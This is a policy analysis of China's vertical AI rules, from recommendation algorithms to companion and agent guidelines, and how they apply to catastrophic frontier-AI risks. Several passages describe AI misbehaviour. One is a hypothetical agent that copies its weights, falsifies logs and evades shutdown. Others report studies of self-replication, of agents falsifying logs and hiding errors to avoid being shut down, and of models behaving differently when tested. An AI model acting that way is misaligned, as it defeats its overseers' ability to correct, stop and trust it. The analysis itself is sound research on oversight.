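# China's technology-specific AI rules and the catastrophic risks of frontier AI

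## The rules, the regulators and the risks in question

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through separate rules, each covering one technology or use, and has no general AI law. The first rule took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, videos or products a user sees. The next rules, in 2023, covered "deep synthesis" (using machine learning to generate or alter text, images, sound and video, including deepfakes) and generative AI services such as chatbots. In 2026 regulators turned to AI companions, which simulate a personality and offer sustained emotional contact, and to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, an overview for lawyers, calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each new technology and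 base it on existing laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information.

China's series of AI rules began with worries about online content. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) attributes the first rule to the Communist Party's alarm at Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm instead of an editor to choose what people read. That rule does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The most capable AI models of 2026 raise a different worry. A model that drafts advertisements and school essays may also be able to write code for cyberattacks or guide someone through a laboratory procedure. It would have those abilities whether its developer sold it as a chatbot, a companion or an agent. Can rules written for one technology after another address harms that come from a model's general abilities?

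### Vertical and horizontal regulation

The usual terms for the choice, vertical and horizontal regulation, come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World’s Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023). Vertical regulation sets separate rules for different applications or types of AI, while horizontal regulation uses one comprehensive law to cover AI across technologies and sectors. China leans vertical, with separate rules for recommendation, synthesis and other applications. The European Union leans horizontal, with a single AI Act that sorts uses of AI by risk and sets duties for each tier.

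Neither the Chinese nor the European approach is purely vertical or horizontal. China's first two rules both use an algorithm registry, in which developers file information about their algorithms with the state. The Carnegie Endowment treats the registry as a horizontal element inside a vertical system, since officials can extend it to each new technology and ask for different information each time. It also points out that some Chinese requirements are so vague that regulators can demand almost any change from a company. A rule with a narrow title can therefore apply broadly. "Generative AI" is itself a very broad category that includes nearly every frontier model. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, notes that many observers still describe the Chinese approach as vertical and the European one as horizontal. That description is fair, but whether the Chinese rules miss the gravest risks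 depends on what they require and who must comply.

### The risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that count as frontier change from month to month. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) define an AI catastrophe as one that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They chose a threshold consistent with the most severe tier in China's plan for natural disasters and with California's 2025 law on frontier AI. This threshold is far below human extinction, and an official can take it seriously without any view on superintelligence. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways such a catastrophe could happen: someone misuses dangerous knowledge, or an AI system escapes its developers'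 control.

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could enable mass harm. For example, someone with a little training in biology who wants to grow and spread a pathogen can find the theory in textbooks but lacks the practical knowledge. A model that can diagnose one failed attempt after another might supply it. Many of the model's answers could individually pass for ordinary laboratory advice, so the danger is hard to catch by screening for forbidden content. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help such novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from over 30 countries, including China. Large cyberattacks are the other standard example. Shen (2026) reports in the South China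 Morning Post that the American company Anthropic unsettled industries around the world in April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The company at first restricted the model to selected American organisations, amid warnings that it could also make bioweapons easier to develop.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. For example, an agent that runs a company's servers might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to rented machines elsewhere, falsify the logs, and keep working there after the engineers shut down the original. Definitions differ in how much has to go wrong. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models,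 as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a broader definition, under which humans need only lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

There is less evidence for loss of control than for misuse, though it is growing. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model copied what the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights to a new server. In February 2026 they still judged that then-current AI systems could not operate unsupervised for as long as a real escape would require, and that they posed no immediate risk of one. By August, however, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cited new studies of self-replication and resistance to shutdown, and described highly autonomous, goal-directed systems as "an imminent concern" based on early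 signs.

For a regulator, the useful part of the analysis by Bengio and colleagues is the three conditions it gives for a loss of control. The system would need all three: the ability to undermine control, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or permission to run code and move money. Inspecting a chatbot's answers would reveal little about the setting and perhaps not much about the propensity, since models increasingly produce different outputs when they detect that they are being tested.

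Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier for all this to concern them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by counting the days back to the first public proprietary model that reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify) was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the gap at four months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that it could widen to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). These figures compare general performance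 with models already on the market. They do not measure dangerous capabilities, and the leading laboratories may have stronger models in private. Still, on any of these estimates, an ability that appears in a public American model could appear in a Chinese one within a year, quite possibly as a free download. The number of developers adds to the difficulty. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and dozens of strong contenders in China.

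### What binds and what does not

Official Chinese texts on AI differ greatly in legal force, and English-language accounts often don't distinguish between them. The main types are listed below, from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; prevails over all the others | Cybersecurity Law, amended in October 2025 |
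| Departmental rule | A ministry or similar body, often several together | Binding, within the limits of higher law | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authority | Binding | GB 45438-2025, on labels for AI-generated content |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authority | Voluntary, but regulators use it as a benchmark | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services |
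| Guidance | Technical committees and other official bodies | None | AI Safety Governance Framework |

The administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below statutes and above departmental rules. Most of the AI-specific duties in force come from departmental rules. Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a departmental rule must implement a law or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. Without such a basis, it may not add to the obligations of companies or citizens or expand the powers of the department that issues it. A rule requiring developers to test whether their models can help with weapons would therefore need such a basis. The amended Cybersecurity Law may provide one. Its new Article 20 commits the state to stronger risk prevention and security supervision for AI. The article sets no detailed duties, but The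 Legal 500 interprets it as a basis for further rules.

China's standardisation law, in SESEC's English version, *Standardization Law of People’s Republic of China* (2017), forbids anyone to make, sell, import or supply a product or service that fails a mandatory standard, while the state only "encourages" the use of recommended ones. But recommended standards can still have legal consequences. A company must disclose which standards it follows, and it is liable in civil law if its products or services fall short of them. Recommended standards can also spell out what a binding duty requires. The 2023 rule on generative AI requires a security assessment before certain services open to the public, and the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 supplies concrete criteria for it, as Zhang and colleagues explain. A developer who ignores that standard may find it hard to pass the assessment.

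Guidance, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework, is not binding. The framework lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of control among the risks of AI. Drafts, however detailed, are not binding either until the issuing body adopts them.

### Who does what

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the party-state body that oversees the internet, data and most public AI services. It drafted the first AI rules, runs algorithm filing and security assessments, and leads enforcement against online services, but it seldom acts alone. Where a matter falls within the authority of several departments, the *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* calls for a joint rule or a State Council regulation, and the early AI rules were issued jointly. According to Sheehan, the CAC issued the drafts of the first two by itself, and the ministries for industry and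 public security then co-signed the final texts. The market regulator also signed the rule on recommendation algorithms.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance and turns general duties into technical requirements. It wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework with the national computer emergency response team. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the committee has set up a working group on AI safety, and says this may speed up national standards on the subject.

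The ministries have other interests. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology both promotes and helps regulate the AI industry, and it co-issued the 2026 measures on ethics review. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research policy, which connects it to models the public has not yet used. The Ministry of Public Security, the national police, pursues fraud, deepfake offences and cybercrime.

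The Ministry of State Security, responsible for intelligence and counter-espionage, has become more vocal about AI risks. Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official texts, summarises its warnings that AI can help create weapons and aid espionage against China, along with many about threats to ideology. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Yet the ministry signed neither of the first two AI rules. The registry was developed in an agency that deals mainly with online information, while other parts of the state presumably hold much of its knowledge of weapons and espionage. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds a comparable problem in the United States, where no single institution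 is clearly responsible for evaluating frontier models or deciding on their release.

### Four questions for each part of the system

A filing duty, a test, an emergency plan and a fine serve different purposes, and a regime can be strict about one thing but not cover another. These parts can be compared by asking four questions about each.

1. Does it cover the model? Many Chinese duties attach to a service that a company offers to the public. A laboratory can train a dangerous model, and use it in-house for months, before any such service exists.

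2. Does the regulator learn of the danger? A thick file on training data and blocked keywords tells an official nothing about whether the model can plan a cyberattack. The information has to concern the ability itself, and it has to reach someone who can judge it.

3. Can the regulator act before harm is done? With a hosted chatbot, officials can order changes or shut the service down. Once a developer has published the weights, copies are beyond recall, so the last useful moment comes before publication. With loss of control it may come earlier still, before the developer gives the system access to its own computers.

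4. Does anything oblige the developer to look? Companies sometimes test for dangerous capabilities of their own accord. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, has evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without publishing the results. A developer that volunteers such tests can also drop them, or keep an unwelcome result to itself.

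## How the rules followed one another, from recommendation feeds to AI agents

Most of China's AI rules began as responses to problems with a particular product. Regulators tended to issue a rough rule quickly, then write a fuller one when the first proved inadequate. Sheehan, in a history of the early rules published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), thinks this is often deliberate, because officials can see which interventions work and build on those. As a result, a duty designed for news apps can end up applying to a chatbot that writes computer code.

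### Recommendation algorithms

ByteDance created Toutiao in 2012, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine Caijing that Toutiao was not a media company, needed no editor-in-chief and should not try to instil values in its users. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, responded the same month with an editorial arguing that algorithms made editors more necessary. In September 2017 its website ran three articles on three consecutive days attacking Toutiao and similar apps over vulgar content, the narrow range of what users read, and copyright. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised publicly.

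Sheehan considers control over content the main motive, since the party could hold a human editor responsible for featuring the wrong story, though Toutiao also had problems with copyright and deceptive medical advertisements.

The CAC first tried to regulate recommendation algorithms in December 2019, when it told platforms, in broad provisions on online content, to use personalisation to promote "positive" material. A year later the party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on a list of internet matters that needed legislation. The CAC published a draft of dedicated rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, four agencies signed the final version that December, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022.

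Much of the final text, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), concerns what people see. Providers must promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and lists of popular searches, and must enable staff to intervene manually in the results. When they discover illegal information, they must stop its spread, delete it and report it to the authorities. Users gain the right to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags an app has attached to them.

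Article 20, on workers, has a different origin. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a long investigation of food-delivery riders, whose routes, deadlines and pay depended on the algorithms of two companies, Meituan and Ele.me. It described riders running red lights to meet their deadlines, and one who died under a bus. The investigation, which drew on years of surveys by Chinese labour sociologists, went viral, and state media joined the criticism. In July 2021 seven agencies told the platforms to stop setting delivery times with "the strictest algorithm". The CAC's draft came a month later and included a duty to protect the pay and rest of workers who are assigned jobs by an algorithm. Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the Renwu investigation had prompted Article 20.

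That duty is vaguely worded, but it had some effect. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan in 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan stated in its public filing that its system calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Anecdotal evidence suggests the work is still gruelling, so it is hard to say how much the riders gained.

Other clauses forbid unreasonable price discrimination based on a shopper's habits and require providers to protect minors from addiction. The final text added protection for older people against fraud and a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices. Sheehan attributes the monopoly clause to the market regulator, which joined only for the final version. The final text also dropped the draft's ban on discriminatory or biased user tags.

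The provisions also created the algorithm registry. Chinese authorities have long kept registers of things as varied as building projects and the colour of cars, and the CAC had set one up for blockchain services in 2019. Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment paper identifies two possible sources for the idea of registering algorithms. The legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed it in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Later, an expert consulted by the CAC pointed to New York City's directory, which tells citizens about the algorithms that city agencies use. The Chinese registry instead mainly gives the government information about companies.

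Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise society must file within ten working days of launch and carry out a security assessment. Filing after launch may be early enough for a news feed, but would be late for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

### From deepfakes to "deep synthesis"

In February 2019 an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama with one actress's face replaced by another's. He took it down within two days, amid an outcry about copyright and consent. By April a subcommittee of the legislature had proposed amendments to the civil code against faking a person's likeness with information technology. In August Zao, a face-swapping app, became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. In November the CAC and two other bodies issued a rule that banned the use of deep learning for fake news and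 required labels on false audio and video. Sheehan suspects they wrote it in a hurry, since its scope and labelling duty were vague.

The CAC knew far more about controlling content than about machine learning. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include companies, universities and state bodies, to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee drafted a pledge for companies that run recommendation systems, collected examples of deepfake software, and worked on ways to test detection tools. Officials may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and sometimes ask outsiders to draft parts of it. This gives companies and scholars a real chance to shape a rule before the public sees it.

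Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, used that chance. In May 2020 its research institute published a report arguing that the word "deepfake" stigmatised a technology with many legitimate uses in film, education and health care. The report proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. In January 2022 the CAC published a draft regulation on deep synthesis. Sheehan could not establish how the term got into the draft. Tencent's report had described much more than face swaps, and the regulation also covered much more, including machine-written text. Tencent may have helped bring about a rule that was milder but applied to far more of its products.

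Three agencies signed the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes "question-and-answer dialogues" in its definition of deep synthesis. So when the provisions took effect on 10 January 2023, they already applied to chatbots that few people in China had heard of when officials wrote the rules.

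The provisions adopted the recommendation rule's filing duty. In the translation published by CYRILLA, a collection of laws on digital rights, Article 19 requires providers to follow the filing procedure in the earlier rule. It also extends the duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology to other providers. This extension matters for AI because the company that builds a model is often not the one whose name is on the app.

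Most of the additions deal with deception and tracing who is responsible for it. Providers must verify users' real identities and review what users type in and what the system produces. They must mark generated content and add a conspicuous label where it could mislead the public. Anyone offering a tool that edits faces or voices must prompt users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing.

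Article 15 goes a little further by requiring a security assessment of tools that can generate "special items" or scenarios which might involve national security, the nation's image or the public interest. A determined regulator might try to apply this to a model that designs weapons, but the text gives weak support for that reading. The clause does not define "special items", it appears beside a clause on faces and voices, and the rule is mostly about misleading media.

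### The draft and the final rule on generative AI

ChatGPT could do much more than regulators had expected of a text generator when they wrote the deep synthesis rule. The CAC published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and invited comments until 10 May. Seven agencies issued the final Interim Measures on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August.

The draft again dealt largely with harms from information. Translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), it required generated content to reflect socialist core values and barred subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. It also covered discrimination, personal data, intellectual property and addiction. It went further than earlier rules in regulating how a model is made, with duties covering the training data and the people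 who label it.

Several of these duties became weaker in the final version, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The draft required providers to ensure that their training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no company that trains on a large part of the internet could guarantee. The final text requires them to take "effective measures" to increase those qualities. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as replacing a duty to achieve a result with a duty to make an effort.

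The clause on bad outputs changed in a similar way. If a model produced forbidden content, the draft gave the provider three months to keep it from recurring by retraining the model or taking similar steps. The final text sets no deadline. It requires the provider to stop and remove the illegal content, correct the problem by means such as retraining, and report to the authorities. The difference would matter for a dangerous capability, because a filter blocks certain answers but leaves the ability in the model, where a cleverly worded request may still reach it. Retraining at least tries to change the model itself. Even under the draft, the three months would have begun only after someone noticed a forbidden output.

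The draft also required providers to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering any generative AI product to the public. The final version limits this requirement to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise society. Sun and Zeng present the assessment and filing as making up for lighter penalties, but that is hard to reconcile with the draft, which already required both for more services. The penalties did become lighter for breaches that no other law punishes. The draft allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and termination of the service, while the final text allows at most suspension.

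Sun and Zeng mention Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the firms and experts whose comments seem to have influenced these changes. The list of issuing agencies had also grown to include the ministries for science and industry and the state planning commission, whose job is partly to promote technology. The final text has new articles encouraging innovation, computing infrastructure and shared data. It also expressly exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

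Some changes went the other way. The draft required providers to cut off users who broke the law or violated business ethics, and listed writing malicious software as one example. The final text drops the examples and covers illegal activities in general, but it adds duties to keep records and report the user to the authorities. This clause comes closer than anything else in the 2023 measures to dealing with the misuse of a dangerous capability. If a user asked a chatbot for help breaking into a power company's network, and the provider noticed, the provider would have to act and tell the authorities. The clause does not require the provider to find out beforehand whether its model could give such help.

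At least on paper, the measures also made the provider responsible for what a model writes. Article 9 treats the provider as a "producer" of online information content, a category from the CAC's 2019 content rules. Sun and Zeng point out that the category fits awkwardly, because users' prompts lead to the content and the provider may never see it. The rule probably makes providers cautious. A company that may be held responsible for its chatbot's output has a strong reason to screen it, but much less reason to study abilities that never produce forbidden text.

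### Labels for generated content

By 2025 three rules already mentioned labels. The recommendation rule required platforms to mark generated content that lacked a label, the deep synthesis rule required visible and hidden marks, and the generative AI rule referred providers to the deep synthesis rule. The CAC's labelling measures, released in March 2025 and in effect from 1 September, turned these duties into a working system. They came with a mandatory national standard on how to make the labels, as Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains.

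The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025) distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit ones, which go into a file's metadata and include the provider's name or code and a reference number. The main addition is a set of duties for platforms. When a user uploads a video, the platform must check for an implicit label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If there is no implicit label but the user declares the video to be synthetic, the platform must tell viewers that it might be AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it must label the video as suspected AI-generated content. Users can ask a provider for content without an explicit label, but they then take on the duty to label it, and the provider must keep logs for at least six months.

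The main worry behind the labelling rules was false information. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* cites one of many AI-generated rumours, a story that spread in March 2025 about a male celebrity's gambling losses in Macau. It also quotes Zhang Linghan, a law professor, who said the measures should limit false content and make it easier to trace. According to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), companies including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Douyin introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools to comply.

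Labels can help against fraud and forged evidence, but they do very little to prevent the misuse of dangerous knowledge, because instructions for growing a pathogen work just as well when they are labeled as AI-generated.

### Companions and emotional dependence

The rule on human-like companions moved further from information control than any earlier rule. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence alongside cybersecurity and information security among the growing risks of these services. Two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 贾 and 龙 (2026), write in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that press reports of extreme incidents had made regulation more urgent.

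On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). The draft required providers to recognise when a user was in an extreme emotional state or becoming dependent, and to intervene. After two hours of continuous use, the service had to remind the user to take a break. Providers could not design services with the goal of replacing human contact or controlling users' minds, and they needed separate consent to train models on users' conversations. Singer and Sheehan warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026) that the draft could place significant new burdens on the makers of companions and chatbots.

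Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Latham & Watkins, 2026). As with the generative AI rules, the final text was easier on industry than the draft. The draft applied to any product that imitated human personality and interacted emotionally with people, while Article 2 of the final measures covers only services with continuous emotional interaction (Japanese translation in City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). The final measures expressly exclude tutoring bots and productivity assistants (aisafetychina, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, 2026).

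The final rules also changed what a service must do when a user states an intention to commit suicide or self-harm. The draft required a person to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A service with millions of users would have needed trained staff on duty at all hours. The final Article 13 keeps the duty to contact someone but replaces the human takeover with "necessary intervention measures". This is a real loss for human control, because the draft clause was one of the few Chinese AI rules that specified when a person must replace the machine.

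Protection for minors became stricter. The draft had one "minor mode" and allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's consent. The final measures require different modes for different ages and parental consent for children under 14. They also forbid virtual partners and virtual relatives for all minors, as Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reports.

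The draft's third article lists preventing abuse and loss of control (*shikong*) as an aim of supervision. *Shikong* is the usual Chinese word for AI escaping human control, but the rest of the draft does not follow up on it. The security assessment covers the number and ages of users, how long they use the service, how the provider handles emergencies and complaints, and whether it complies with the rest of the rule. A provider could address all of these points without testing what its model can do.

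### What builds up

Four duties recur through the series. The table shows where each appears, with the companion draft standing for the newest rule.

| Instrument | Filing | Security assessment | Labels | Responsibility for content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation (2022) | Art. 24: after launch | Art. 27 | Art. 9: mark unlabelled synthetic content | Art. 9: stop, delete and report illegal content |
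| Deep synthesis (2023) | Art. 19: also for suppliers of the technology | Arts. 15 and 20 | Arts. 16–18: visible and hidden marks | Art. 10: review inputs and outputs |
| Generative AI (2023) | Art. 17: refers to the 2022 rule | Art. 17 | Art. 12: refers to deep synthesis | Art. 9: provider counts as producer |
| Labelling (2025) | Art. 12: filing must include labelling materials | Art. 12: the same for assessments | Arts. 4–6: format and checks | Art. 6: platforms check uploads |
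| Companions (draft, 2025) | Art. 25: with yearly review | Arts. 21–22 | Art. 16: tell users they are talking to AI | Art. 7: list of banned content |

The later rules often refer to the earlier ones instead of repeating them. A company that offers a chatbot to the public therefore has to consult the 2023 measures for its general duties, the 2022 provisions for filing requirements, and the deep synthesis provisions for labelling requirements. The labelling measures also apply to every provider that falls under any of the three. Regulators can move quickly when a new technology arrives because most of the rules and procedures they need already exist.

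But the newer rules also kept the triggers and priorities of the older ones. The CAC first applied the public-opinion test to online services that could spread a message or gather a crowd, and it now uses the test to decide which generative AI services must file. A model's ability to help a novice grow a virus has little to do with public opinion. A popular chatbot will still have to file, and officials will then have a record of it, a responsible company and some power to demand changes.

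The series shows that the list of harms can grow. All five rules deal with information control, but they have also come to cover delivery riders' working conditions, prices and teenagers' mental health. A draft clause on riders appeared less than a year after a magazine article about them. Each of these harms had visible victims, a public outcry or both, and the rules addressed it by regulating companies that the CAC already supervised. Catastrophic risks from AI have so far produced few visible victims.

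### Guidelines for agents

Content rules hardly address the risks of AI agents, because an agent can do damage without producing any prohibited content. Early in 2026 the agent OpenClaw attracted a surge of attention in China, and cybersecurity authorities issued a series of warnings. TC260 followed with a 90-page report on agent safety. According to aisafetychina's summary, it identifies 11 threats in how agents perceive, plan, remember and act, and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Most of the threats are everyday ones, such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools. The proposed measures also include limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for intervening in a running system.

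The joint guidelines on agents came in May 2026. They are not binding, though an agent that generates text or code for the public still falls under the binding 2023 measures. The guidelines address "operational loss of control", intervention, recovery and the user's final decision. They are closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than any earlier binding rule.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, and the agent starts paying invoices that do not exist. Intervention would mean an employee can stop it partway through. Recovery would mean restoring the accounts and systems to a sound state. The user's final decision would mean a large payment waits until someone approves it. Such an operational failure is much smaller than an AI system permanently escaping from its developer, but some of the same safeguards would help with both.

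They help less if the agent works against them. In a study described by aisafetychina, researchers at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave agents tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten frontier models misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Some agents that detected a risk of being shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. These dilemmas were artificial, and the rates for ordinary work are surely lower. Still, an employee who relies on the agent's own logs may not know that it needs to be stopped.

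Recovery looks more achievable, at least for contained failures. A team at Tianjin University built AIR, a system that monitors an agent, detects incidents, guides the agent through repairs and writes new rules to prevent a repeat. Its success rates for detecting incidents, repairing them and removing their cause each exceeded 90%. The repairs use the agent's own tools, so the method seems to need a cooperative agent. It would also do nothing about copies of the agent on machines outside the company's control.

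Leaving the final decision to the user protects people from an agent that misunderstands them or goes too far, but it doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, since someone attacking a hospital's network would approve every step. The developer or provider has to supply the safeguard against that kind of misuse. TC260's planned standards could make some of this more concrete. The first is likely to be a general security framework for agents, and others would cover testing and how agents work together.

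## Which models and activities the rules cover

A few phrases near the start of each rule determine whether these duties apply to a given model, and none of them refers to what the model can do. The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis apply to companies that use these technologies to provide an "internet information service". The generative AI measures apply to those who use generative AI to provide services "to the public" in mainland China. The filing and security assessment duties apply only if the service also has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

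### The phrases that trigger a duty

The term "internet information service" predates all of the AI rules. The State Council's 2000 measures on such services define it as providing information to online users through the internet. This definition easily covers a news site, a search engine or a chatbot, but it does not naturally cover a model that a company runs on its own servers for its own engineers.

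The generative AI measures do not define "the public". An app for consumers is clearly public. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), an analysis of the filing and assessment duties by two lawyers at Han Kun, warns that a product sold only to businesses may be public too, and so may a test version once enough people are using it. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a law-firm overview that runs to mid-2026, says the phrase "has a very wide interpretation". The territorial limit is clearer. A translator's note by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Chinese word *jingnei*, literally "inside the borders", excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

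The public-opinion test comes from rules on security assessments that the CAC and the police issued in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Article 2 covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming, mini-apps and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could "incite the public to engage in specific activities" (DigiChina, *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China*, 2018). The China Media Project described the targets at the time as services that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action. The 2018 rules also require providers to assess the risk of "losing control", but the phrase refers to control over social mobilisation.

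The 2018 rules also list the events that require an assessment. These include the use of a new technology or a marked growth in users, if either leads to "major changes" in a service's public opinion properties or its capacity to mobilise people. If a chatbot's developer replaced the underlying model with one far better at finding flaws in software, but left the app, its audience and its functions unchanged, the wording of this clause would not obviously require a new assessment, although officials can demand one by written notice.

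In practice lawyers read the test broadly. Xie and Zhao advise that a service may meet it if its direct or indirect audience is fairly open and made up of unspecified users, or if people can comment, leave messages or post. Nearly every popular chatbot would qualify on that reading, but the reading doesn't change what the test measures. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, a proposal for certifying AI systems, conclude that Chinese risk classification turns mainly on a system's capacity to shape political discourse. The grading system in the recommendation rule is somewhat wider. Article 23, in DigiChina's translation, also lists the number of users, the importance of the data and how far the algorithm interferes in what users do. An official could perhaps apply the last criterion to a powerful agent, but it concerns the users of a service, so it doesn't cover a model that has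 no users outside the company.

### The exemption for development and internal use

Article 2 of the generative AI measures exempts companies, industry associations, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that "research, develop, and use" generative AI, in AGORA's text, but have not offered it to the mainland public. Unlike some foreign laws, the measures set no threshold for training compute, so a company that trains the most capable model in the country can rely on the exemption, as can a university group with a small experimental model.

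The April 2023 draft had no such clause. Its scope article began with "develop and use", as Han Kun's comparison of the two texts shows, and 川島 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, reads it as covering everything from development to the finished service. But the same sentence ended with services for the mainland public, so a laboratory that never offered such a service could have argued that even the draft did not apply to it. The final text deleted "develop" and settled that question in the laboratory's favour, but the change probably removed less control over purely internal models than the deletion suggests.

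The drafters had practical reasons for the change. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), also at Han Kun, write in *平衡与发展* that the change greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development. It also reassured the many companies that wanted to use generative AI to make their own staff more productive. A factory that gave its accountants a writing assistant might have had to meet duties meant for publishers without the change.

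Article 7 of the measures does cover training. It requires lawful sources of data and base models, respect for intellectual property and personal information, and efforts to improve data quality. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites the measures' attention to training as a sign that Chinese governance is moving towards more general regulation, but notes that few Chinese rules so far have been aimed at frontier AI itself. The duties in Article 7 bind "providers", and a company becomes a provider by offering a service, so the duties apply to models that are being prepared for public release or have already been released. They also regulate what goes into a model, and a model trained entirely on lawful data can still be dangerous.

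The scope of the exemption is open to dispute. In both the Chinese text and the translation, it protects organisations that have not provided generative AI services to the public. Read literally, this might mean that a company loses the exemption for all its models on the day it launches a chatbot. But the first paragraph of Article 2 limits the measures to the use of generative AI for public services, so a separate model that does not serve the public would fall outside them even without an exemption. The second reading, which a company's lawyers would certainly choose, seems better.

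### One developer, from training to export

Take an imaginary developer in Hangzhou that trains a very large model and then uses it in five ways, one after another.

China's AI rules do not require a developer to tell anyone that it has begun training a model, how much computing power it is using or what the finished model can do. A developer that intends to release the model has good reason to follow Article 7 of the measures from the start, because it will later be accountable for the training data. If it does not plan to release the model, or has not decided, the measures do not yet impose any duty on it.

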